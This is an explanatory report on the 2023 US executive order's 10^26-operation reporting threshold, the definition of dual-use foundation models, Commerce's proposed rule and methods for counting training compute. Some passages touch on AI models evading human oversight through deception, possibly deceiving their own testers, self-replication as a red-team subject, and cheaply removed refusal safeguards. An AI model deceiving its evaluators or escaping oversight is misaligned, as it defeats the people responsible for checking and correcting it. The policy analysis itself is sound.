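# The 10^26-operation threshold and the definition of dual-use foundation models in the 2023 US executive order on AI

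## What did the 2023 order ask AI developers to report, and when?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI), published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order instructs US government agencies, using powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. Most of this order set tasks for those agencies, but section 4.2 also affected private companies, because it directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from those building "dual-use foundation models". Roughly speaking, these are large, broadly applicable AI models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk.

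Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (the general threshold). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which records the order of the units in DNA, RNA or proteins, the figure was 10^23 (the biological threshold). President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, but lawmakers have continued to use the 10^26 figure in later rules.

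### Models, weights and red teams

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. A computer sets the weights during training by running examples through the model, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models usually train by predicting the next fragment of a text.

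A foundation model is trained on broad data so that developers can build many different products on it. Post-training follows the first large training run. It may involve fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Anyone who copies a model's weights can, with suitable hardware, run the model or train it further without the developer's consent. The order therefore asked developers to report on physical and network security as well as on the model's behaviour.

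The order defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and says that dedicated teams usually do it. For instance, a red team might try to get a model to give instructions for growing a pathogen, which its developer has trained it to refuse.

### A total, not a speed

Training a model consists almost entirely of arithmetic, and an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The order counted operations on integers (whole numbers) the same as operations on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

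10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or a hundred million billion billion. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so the general threshold of 10^26 is a thousand times the biological threshold of 10^23.

Engineers abbreviate "floating-point operation" to FLOP. They also use FLOPS to mean floating-point operations per second, which measures a computer's speed rather than how much computation it has done. People often confuse the two. A September 2024 Associated Press report, which ABC News ran as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the reporting trigger as 10^26 floating-point operations per second, or 100 septillion "calculations each second". The order's thresholds for models are total numbers of operations, not rates.

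The general threshold was a total number of operations, not a rate, as the Associated Press mistakenly reported. The order did use a rate in its separate test for computing clusters, which it set at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real hardware falls short of its theoretical maximum, so the run would take longer, and a cluster a tenth as fast would need ten times as long, but the total and the duty to report would be the same. If the threshold had been a rate, a developer would have needed a million clusters running at once at 10^20 operations per second before it applied, which nobody has come close to building.

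The same report clearly explains what an operation is. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared operations to typing two numbers into a calculator and adding or multiplying them, "ten trillion times or a hundred trillion times". A hundred trillion, or 10^14, is only a trillionth of the general threshold.

### What section 4.2 required

Subsection 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, which ran out on 28 January 2024, to start requiring information "on an ongoing basis". The duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so a company with firm plans and no model yet was already within reach. The Federal Register text lists what such a company had to provide:

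- its ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce these models, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process;
- who owned and who held the weights of any such model, and how the company protected them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, for example by fixing the weaknesses that the tests exposed.

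Test results were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, which had 270 days to produce it. Until then, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and help to exploit them; whether software or tools could be used to influence "real or virtual events"; and whether it could replicate or spread itself. This interim requirement covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested its model for biological weapons risks had nothing to report on that subject.

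The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied to individuals and other organisations as well as companies, whether they meant to train a model or rent the machines out.

Subsection 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that determined which models and clusters had to be reported. The Secretary was first to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order's two thresholds for models and one for clusters were interim conditions that applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". Subsection 4.2(a) covered planned training, but the interim condition referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.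 Read strictly, this would have let a company withhold a training plan until it had carried the plan out, which was almost certainly not the aim. Commerce's later proposal fixed this by expressly covering planned runs.

Subsection 4.2(c) also used the 10^26 threshold, this time for foreign customers of US cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet. The concern was that some of these customers might train models for cyberattacks. Commerce was to propose regulations requiring the US provider, rather than the developer, to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to give the provider the same information. The 10^26 figure was again an interim threshold, but the training also had to take place on a cluster that met the order's hardware test. The duty on developers rested on the Defense Production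 Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president call on private industry for the national defence, while the cloud provisions drew on the president's emergency economic powers.

Section 4.2 only required developers to report information. It did not require a licence or forbid anyone to train, sell or give away a model of any size. Some critics overlooked this. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, quoted by ABC News, objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do", and asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of 10^26 operations. Under the federal order, the developer could have trained the model but would have had to report it to the Commerce Department. His complaint applied better to a California bill that used the same threshold and attached safety obligations to it.

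### The survey and the proposed rule

Commerce gave the job of collecting the reports to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is best known for administering export controls but also routinely surveys industries that matter to defence. BIS used its survey power first. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The answers are not public, because the Defense Production Act forbids BIS to disclose them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

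The order called for reporting "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not satisfy, so on 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the reporting permanent. It applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law together with their foreign branches. Universities and non-profit laboratories counted as companies. The law firm Steptoe (2024) pointed out that the text did not mention subsidiaries, which suggested that a US developer's foreign subsidiary might fall outside the rule.

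Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a covered person would email BIS to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct incomplete answers, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company that had given notice once and then had nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS left out models trained primarily on biological sequences because it planned to cover them in a separate survey.

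The questions would cover the order's topics, but the Federal Register text adds that they "may not be limited to" these, and it includes a general heading for anything bearing on safety, reliability or national security. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, saw this open-ended power to ask questions as the most important part of the rule. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) argued that companies sharing information voluntarily choose what to share and when, whereas under the rule BIS would choose, and companies that did not comply could face civil and criminal penalties. Steptoe noted that BIS could not have used the rule to make a company take any particular safety measure, though the firm expected some companies to improve their practices once they saw the questions.

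BIS estimated that reporting would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected at most 15 companies to be above the thresholds, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, thought BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have had to file the reports, did not object to mandatory reporting itself. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted two reports a year instead of four, more time to answer, some changes to the definitions and secure handling of the replies. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

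The more serious dispute was over legal authority. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president gather information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which is why so much of the proposal is about armaments. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on dual-use foundation models, so the government had to know who was building the models, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them. In BIS's announcement, Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the rule as an extension of the bureau's long practice of surveying the defence industry.

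Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, replied in its comment that the Act is an emergency statute and that the government should not use it in ordinary times for purposes not directly linked to defence production. Bullock thought this was a respectable policy argument but a poor legal one. He seems to be right about the text, since section 705 is broadly worded and Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. He acknowledged that BIS had less support from precedent. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of a single industry, including a 1994 BIS study of artificial intelligence, and a standing duty with no end date was new.

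### Revocation

Comments on BIS's proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when the administration changed. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The revocation ended Commerce's instruction to collect the reports.

Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the proposed rule, because BIS had also cited the Defense Production Act itself and an older order that delegates powers under the Act, and both remained available. The bureau's regulatory agenda for spring 2025, a list of pending rules, still had it at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence that anyone was working on the rule,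 since items can stay on these lists for a long time. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* set out the most important BIS actions for the 2026 fiscal year, naming export controls on AI, copper tariffs and drones, but not the reporting rule.

BIS had proposed to add its reporting duty as a new section 702.7 of Title 15. In the official online edition, eCFR's *Title 15*, part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, so BIS had not put the rule into force eighteen months after the revocation. No formal notice of withdrawal has come to light, and Commerce most likely took no further action on the proposal. No permanent conditions replaced the interim ones in Biden's order while it was in force.

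## How did the order define a dual-use foundation model?

Section 3(k) of the order set five conditions for a dual-use foundation model, and a model had to meet all of them. In the Federal Register text, it is an AI model that:

- has learned from "broad data";
- "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it mostly trains without examples that people have labelled;
- has "at least tens of billions" of parameters;
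- can be put to use in many different settings;
- "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

Before training starts, a company knows a model's data, training method, size and intended range of uses, but it usually cannot know how well the model will perform at dangerous tasks until it has trained and tested it. This difference causes most of the difficulty in fitting the definition to the 10^26 threshold.

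### Data, training method, size and range

The order defines "AI model" and "model weight" but not "broad data" or "self-supervision". The data condition clearly includes a model trained on a large share of the public web and excludes one trained only on chest X-rays. A model trained on every published chemistry paper is harder to classify, because its data are plentiful but cover a single subject.

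Predicting the next fragment of a text counts as self-supervision because the text itself shows whether the prediction was right. Developers usually follow this with post-training that relies on human judgements, and the word "generally" keeps such models inside the definition. If "generally" means only that models of this class tend to use self-supervision, a model trained in some other way could also qualify, and the condition would exclude almost nothing.

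The size condition, "at least tens of billions" of parameters, is ambiguous because the minimum could be ten billion or twenty. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, took it to mean ten. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that the order had commissioned, acknowledged as a limitation that the definition excluded many highly capable models with downloadable weights because they had fewer than ten billion parameters. Better designs and training methods were letting small models match older and larger ones, and NTIA thought that the number of parameters needed for advanced abilities might keep falling.

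A developer can also shrink a model on purpose, for example through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists distillation among several techniques that can make a model cheaper to run while maintaining its performance. A smaller copy with eight billion parameters would not be a dual-use foundation model, regardless of its capabilities.

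The requirement of "a wide range of contexts" excludes specialised systems, such as a weather forecaster or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, however good they are. The order gives no minimum number of contexts, so it is unclear whether the definition covers a model that only writes and repairs software, but does so in fifty programming languages and for thousands of applications.

### High performance at dangerous tasks

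The definition covers risks to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The same words appear in the USA PATRIOT Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which the order adopts two paragraphs earlier. They are broad enough that a model that was very good at manipulating financial markets could qualify under economic security, even if it had no use in weapons. They do not naturally cover a model that discriminates against job applicants or invents facts, though the order dealt with discrimination elsewhere.

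Read strictly, the condition requires only that a model be good at a task that poses a serious risk. A model could therefore meet it even if it gave an attacker no more help than a search engine or an older program already provided.

The order does not explain what counts as a high level of performance, or whether to compare the model with an expert, a beginner or other software. Whether a model meets the definition can therefore depend on which test the developer picks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST, warned about this in draft guidance for developers. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) says that inexpensive early tests may suggest a model has a dangerous ability which then fails to show up under more realistic conditions.

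"Easily modified" is just as open to interpretation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the reason for the phrase in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), CNAS's annotated copy of the order. He wrote that training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one afterwards may cost only a few hundred. Companies often train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone with access to the weights can cheaply undo that training.

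Those figures describe a clear case of easy modification. The order does not specify who must find a modification easy, though, so it is unclear whether the definition covers one that costs a million dollars and needs a team of specialists, which would be easy for a government but impossible for a student. It is also unclear whether the definition covers improvements that leave a model's weights unchanged, which developers can often make by connecting the model to software tools or writing better instructions for it. The order defines an AI model as a component of an information system and defines an AI system separately, so adding tools arguably changes the system but not the model.

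### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The definition gives three examples of how a model might endanger security. They follow the words "such as by", so a model could also qualify by posing some other danger.

One example is a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Helping with any one of these four activities is enough. A model useful only to experienced weapons scientists would not fit this example, though it might still fall under the definition's general wording.

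Whether a model lowers the barrier "substantially" depends on what people could do without it. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that no existing model gave more help with such weapons than information already on the internet. It also noted that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part, since making the pathogen or chemical takes equipment and practical skill. To measure a model's effect properly, an evaluator has to observe people attempting the task. The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes "uplift" studies, in which people with little expertise attempt a task with an AI assistant, such as a laboratory procedure chosen as a safe substitute for the dangerous one. Even after a well-run study, someone must still decide how large an improvement counts as substantial.

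The order's cyber example covers only "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets. A model that can find flaws but cannot use them to attack a system does not fit this example, nor does one that can break into only a single type of device. A model that only writes convincing fraudulent emails does not fit either, even though NTIA thought that phishing and similar tricks might be where open models helped attackers most in the near term. The definition makes no exception for defenders, so a security company's model that could find and exploit flaws in many systems would have the relevant ability even if the company used it only to fix the flaws.

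The last example is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This could mean a person using a model to hide from the authorities, or the model itself misleading its supervisors. The journalist Timothy B. Lee assumed the second meaning in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published in Understanding AI the day after Biden signed the order. He thought a model capable of deceiving people in ordinary use might also be capable of deceiving its testers. If so, a developer's tests could miss the ability in the models that were best at deception.

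Scharre called all three dangers "somewhat speculative" in November 2023, although he thought the best models already showed early forms of the abilities. The examples also only partly match the red-team results that companies had to report until NIST issued its guidance. Those results were to cover influence over events and self-replication, which the definition does not mention, but the list of test subjects omitted deception, one of the definition's examples.

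### Safeguards and downloadable weights

The last sentence of Section 3(k) says that a model still meets the definition if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards that try to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. For example, a chatbot's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen counts under the order even if the chatbot refuses when asked.

Without this sentence, a company could have argued that its model performed badly at dangerous tasks because it refused to do them. That would have been a poor basis for an exemption. The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance describes safeguards as often "brittle", because a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply when the user rephrases it or adds text. A thief who copied the weights could also run the model without any filters the company had placed around it.

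Developers can go further and try to remove the ability itself. The institute's first draft suggests leaving biological sequence data out of training, or training a model to lose harmful knowledge. If that works, the model has no dangerous ability for a safeguard to hold back, so the sentence on safeguards does not apply and the model would fall outside the definition, unless somebody could easily train the ability back into it.

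The sentence covers both closed and open models, but it matters more in practice for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests, block users and withdraw the model. NTIA explained that a developer who publishes the weights loses these controls, because users can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and share the altered version. Its example was Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take the file down. For a model like this, "could be easily modified" describes changes that anyone with a copy can try to make.

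Section 4.6 of the order acknowledged both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks, including the removal of safeguards, and it directed Commerce to consult the public and report to the president. Lee asked whether someone who modified another developer's model would have to test the result and report on it, which the order left open. Requiring this would place a heavy burden on small companies and create a great deal of paperwork for the government, but not requiring it would give malicious users an easy way around the rules. BIS later chose less paperwork in its proposal. For models, the proposal required notice only from those who carried out or planned a training run above 10^26 operations, and a cheap modification uses far fewer.

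### How NTIA and NIST used the definition

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It aimed to measure the "marginal" risk of publishing a model's weights, meaning the risk this adds to what closed models and other technologies already create. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

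NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for dual-use foundation models than for models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than ten billion parameters. Oddly, this meant that if an eight-billion-parameter model could already do a certain kind of harm, the same harm from a model twice the size would not count. NTIA did not always keep to the definition. It argued that sufficiently capable biological design tools, which help scientists understand or design biological molecules and organisms, belonged in the discussion at "any scale", even though tools with more than ten billion parameters were only starting to appear.

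NTIA also treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while acknowledging that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities. It called Mixtral 8x7b a dual-use foundation model without presenting evidence that it performed well at dangerous tasks. This is hard to reconcile with NTIA's finding that no current model gave extra help with CBRN weapons. Mixtral might have qualified because of some other danger or after modification, but NTIA seems to have classified it by size and breadth alone.

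The U.S. AI Safety Institute ran into the same problem. The main text of its first draft, also from July 2024, uses "foundation model" as shorthand for the order's full term, but the glossary defines "foundation model" by the data, training, size and range conditions and omits the danger. The shorthand is convenient because a developer deciding what to test cannot yet know whether the model is dangerous, but it makes the category depend on size rather than danger. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, complained that the draft treated all dual-use models as alike.

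The institute's voluntary guidance dealt with deliberate misuse. It advised developers to identify who might misuse a model and how, estimate the model's abilities before building it, protect the weights from theft and test the model before release. Because the order's examples of harm were only illustrations, the institute could add two that the order does not mention: child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The guidance left out many smaller, specialised models, although the institute acknowledged in a note that some image generators of this sort could also cause harm.

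The danger of a model escaping human control received less attention with each draft. The document was about misuse, which hardly covers a model that deceives its own developer, and the first draft reduced the example to a risk that models would "aid deception and obfuscation". The second draft, in January 2025, omitted even that from its opening list of misuse scenarios. It added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, but none on loss of control.

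The second draft also cites a National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024, in which Biden told the institute to write guidance on the risks of dual-use foundation models. The term was therefore also in official use outside the 2023 order. The draft took its central definition from that order, which Trump revoked only days after the draft came out. The public could still comment on the draft for almost eight weeks after the revocation, until 15 March 2025, according to *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

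### Did the number replace the definition or narrow it?

NTIA and the institute could treat the definition loosely because neither was imposing a duty. The reporting requirement was a legal duty, and for it the order used two tests without fully explaining how they fitted together. Subsection 4.2(a) applied to companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", while subsection 4.2(b) applied the interim thresholds to "any model".

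On one reading of the order, the 10^26-operation threshold replaced the definition, so a company had to report any model that exceeded it, whatever the model could do. On another, the threshold narrowed the definition, so the model also had to be at least a potential dual-use foundation model.

The phrase "any model" supports the reading that the threshold replaced the definition, and several commentators read the order that way. Lee wrote that in the short term the order "just sets an arbitrary threshold" for deciding which foundation models needed oversight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise describes 10^26 operations as the figure that triggered reporting. It recommends using such thresholds as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, which means applying them before anyone knows which models are dangerous.

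The narrower reading also has some support. Subsection 4.2(b) refers back to "these reporting requirements", and apart from the duty to report computing clusters, the requirements in 4.2(a) concern dual-use foundation models. Scharre summarised them as a duty on companies training such models. BIS stated in the introduction to its proposed rule in the Federal Register that it intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models "that meet technical conditions", which seems to describe two successive tests.

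Under the order's cloud-computing provision, a model trained above the threshold on a sufficiently powerful cluster "shall be considered" to have abilities that could help with malicious cyber activity, without separate proof. Subsection 4.2(b) has no such wording. The simpler explanation for the difference is that the subsection's rule covers "any model", so it has no need to presume anything about what the model can do. A supporter of the narrower reading could instead infer that the ability still had to be shown separately.

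The choice between the readings makes no difference for a small but dangerous model. Suppose a language model with eight billion parameters, trained with 10^24 operations, were very good at breaking into computers. It would be too small for the definition and its training compute would be a hundredth of the general threshold, so its developer would have had nothing to report. With thirty billion parameters, it might meet the definition but would still be below the threshold. A real case is MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new medicines. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. MegaSyn fails the definition because it is a specialised tool, and the biological threshold would not have covered it either because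 it works with chemical structures.

The two readings would give different results for a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather. The company would have had to report the model if the threshold replaced the definition, but not if the threshold narrowed it, because a weather model has neither broad data nor a wide range of uses. The company could have known this from the start.

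The narrower reading is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model of the same size that turns out to be harmless. Its developer could establish that only by testing it, and the government wanted the reports partly to see the results of such tests. If companies could excuse themselves from reporting by deciding that their own models were safe, officials would never see the evidence behind the decision. The word "potential" in 4.2(a) probably prevents this, because a large general-purpose model can be a potential dual-use foundation model before anyone has tested it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested judging potential in advance by comparing a planned model with similar ones whose abilities developers had already measured. For large language models, then, the two readings would usually have led to the same result.

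The best evidence that the thresholds replaced the definition comes from biology. A model with three billion parameters, trained on protein sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations, would exceed the biological threshold but be far too small to meet the definition, and its data and uses would probably be too narrow as well. If a model had to pass both tests, neither this one nor almost any other biology model that existed when Biden signed the order would have to be reported, so the biological threshold would have applied to almost nothing. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, assumed that the threshold was meant to cover specialised biology models, while the rest of the provision was aimed at general-purpose ones. That must be right, even though the duties to report on models mention only dual-use foundation models and so fit a biology model badly.

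BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 used both tests. Its introduction may have supported the narrower reading, but the binding text required companies to notify BIS of "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The definition applied at the next stage, when BIS would send the company questions about its dual-use foundation models. The weather company would therefore have had to notify BIS, and could then have replied that it had no such models. The biology company would have had to wait for the separate survey.

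## How are training operations counted?

On either reading of the order, a developer had to know how many operations its training run would use. Developers estimate the total either from the model and its data or from the chips and the time they run. The order did not specify which estimate to use or what work to include. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that no standard method existed, but they did not think the details were critical, because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 40 percent amounts to roughly three months' growth, though the details matter more to a company whose model is close to the threshold.

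### Estimating from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous stage of the model and adds the result to a running sum. This calculation, called the "forward pass", takes two operations per parameter per token and produces the model's prediction.

Training adds a "backward pass", in which the computer traces the error in the prediction back through the model. At each parameter it makes two calculations: how much of the error to pass back to the previous stage, and how to change the parameter itself. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter. Together with the forward pass, this makes six:

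training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, counts four operations instead of six for each parameter that a developer freezes so that training cannot change it. The count is lower because the computer still passes the error through frozen parameters but no longer works out how to adjust them.

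Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is a little over a third of the general threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens in advance, so it can estimate the number of operations before training starts. BIS relied on this when it proposed asking developers about runs planned for the next six months. Erben and colleagues thought developers would typically be certain of crossing a threshold only a few weeks before the main run, which suggests that many of the plans reported to BIS would have changed.

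The formula needs adjusting for some models. If a developer trains on the same text several times, every repetition counts. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion training tokens in total. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only some of the parameters process each token, and Erben and colleagues count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token therefore needs about a twentieth of the operations that the plain formula would give. All one trillion parameters would still count towards the "tens of billions" in the order's definition.

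### How large is a 10^26 model?

A large model trained on less text can take the same number of operations as a smaller model trained on more. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. At that ratio, training compute is 6 × 20 × the square of the number of parameters. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^23 would train one with about 29 billion parameters on 580 billion tokens.

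The general threshold of 10^26 operations is therefore about 1,000 times the compute needed to train a model with the "tens of billions" of parameters in the definition. If the minimum was ten billion parameters, as NTIA believed, the threshold is more than 8,000 times the compute needed.

Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run. Meta used about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. It took more operations to train than another example with 3.8 billion parameters. But a developer would have to train a ten-billion-parameter model on about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over a hundred times as many tokens as Meta used. In practice, any conventional language model above the general threshold would have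 had enough parameters to meet the definition.

### Estimating from the chips

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it can perform in theory, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves during training. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 percent. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for the results of other calculations.

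Nvidia's H100, the chip that Meta used for Llama 3.1, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second when it stores numbers in 16 bits. Assuming 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of exactly 10^26 takes about 70 million chip-hours. That would take about six months on Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s, or 29 days on 100,000 of them. The same run would take 47 million chip-hours at 60 percent utilisation and 140 million at 20 percent.

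In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that a large customer could rent an H100 for $2 an hour. At that rate, 70 million chip-hours of 16-bit training would cost about $140 million. Clark's own estimate for the same number of operations was only $69 million. He also assumed 40 percent utilisation, but he assumed 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast, so he needed only 35 million chip-hours. He then added 50 percent for bugs and hardware problems, which raised his estimate to $104 million. The same allowance would raise the 16-bit estimate to about $210 million.

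Clark also priced the run on Nvidia's older A100 chip, which cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. He estimated $119 million before the allowance, assuming 60 percent utilisation and a rent of 80 cents an hour per chip. These estimates cover only chip rental for one run, not salaries or earlier experiments. They also depend on the rent, and each 50-cent increase in the hourly price of an H100 adds $35 million to the cost of the 16-bit run.

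Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Such differences arise partly because the formula leaves out some of the work that chips do. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them later, but the formula counts these operations only once. The European Commission allows developers to leave the repeated work out of their counts.

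A 1.4-fold gap between the two figures could decide whether a company had to report. If the formula gave 8 × 10^25 operations and the chip records gave 1.1 × 10^26, only the second figure would exceed the threshold. Neither the order nor BIS's proposal said which one the company should use. Erben and colleagues recommended making developers calculate both and take the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together), which here is about 9.4 × 10^25, just below the threshold. They also thought that a large gap between the two figures could alert a regulator to undercounting. The Commission, less demanding, lets developers choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent and document their assumptions.

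### The cluster threshold

The order's test for computing clusters used theoretical maximum speed, so utilisation did not matter. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. At a more realistic 40 percent utilisation, it would take 29 days.

A much smaller cluster would also have been practical. With 25,000 H100s, about a quarter of the cluster threshold at 16 bits, a run of 10^26 operations would take less than four months at 40 percent utilisation. Erben and colleagues say leading training runs usually last two to four months. A foreign customer could therefore have rented those chips from a US cloud provider without triggering the order's cloud provision, because the cluster would have been below the hardware threshold.

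The order's hardware test also covered only machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits (billion bits) per second. Chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training, and slow connections leave them idle. BIS proposed to raise the threshold to 300. Its notice in the Federal Register gave no reason, but the change would have excluded clusters with slower connections, which are less suited to training the largest models. Common network links for AI chips at the time ran at 200 or 400 gigabits per second, so a 300-gigabit threshold would have separated the newer equipment from the older. BIS did not make clear whether the figure applied to each link or to all of a machine's links combined. A server with eight 200-gigabit links would exceed the threshold only if the links were combined.

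The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that two machines count as connected if data can travel between them through others. BIS also dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The lawyer Zach Harned had pointed out a weakness in this requirement in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Researchers were learning to train models across separate sites with slower connections between them, so a developer might be able to train a leading model without owning a reportable cluster. BIS's wording covered separate sites only if the connections between them were fast enough.

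### BIS's counting rules

BIS added a rule that a multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, counts as two operations. Chips usually perform it as a single step, so without this rule a company could have halved its total by counting each multiply-add as one operation. The six in the formula also comes from counting a multiply-add as two operations.

BIS excluded "sparsity" from the theoretical maximum for clusters. Some Nvidia chips can run twice as fast if half the parameters in each small group are zero, because the chip skips them. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed, but developers rarely train this way. Clark had to make the same correction by halving the 8-bit speed on Nvidia's data sheet, and complained that the sheet did not give enough information to show that this was necessary.

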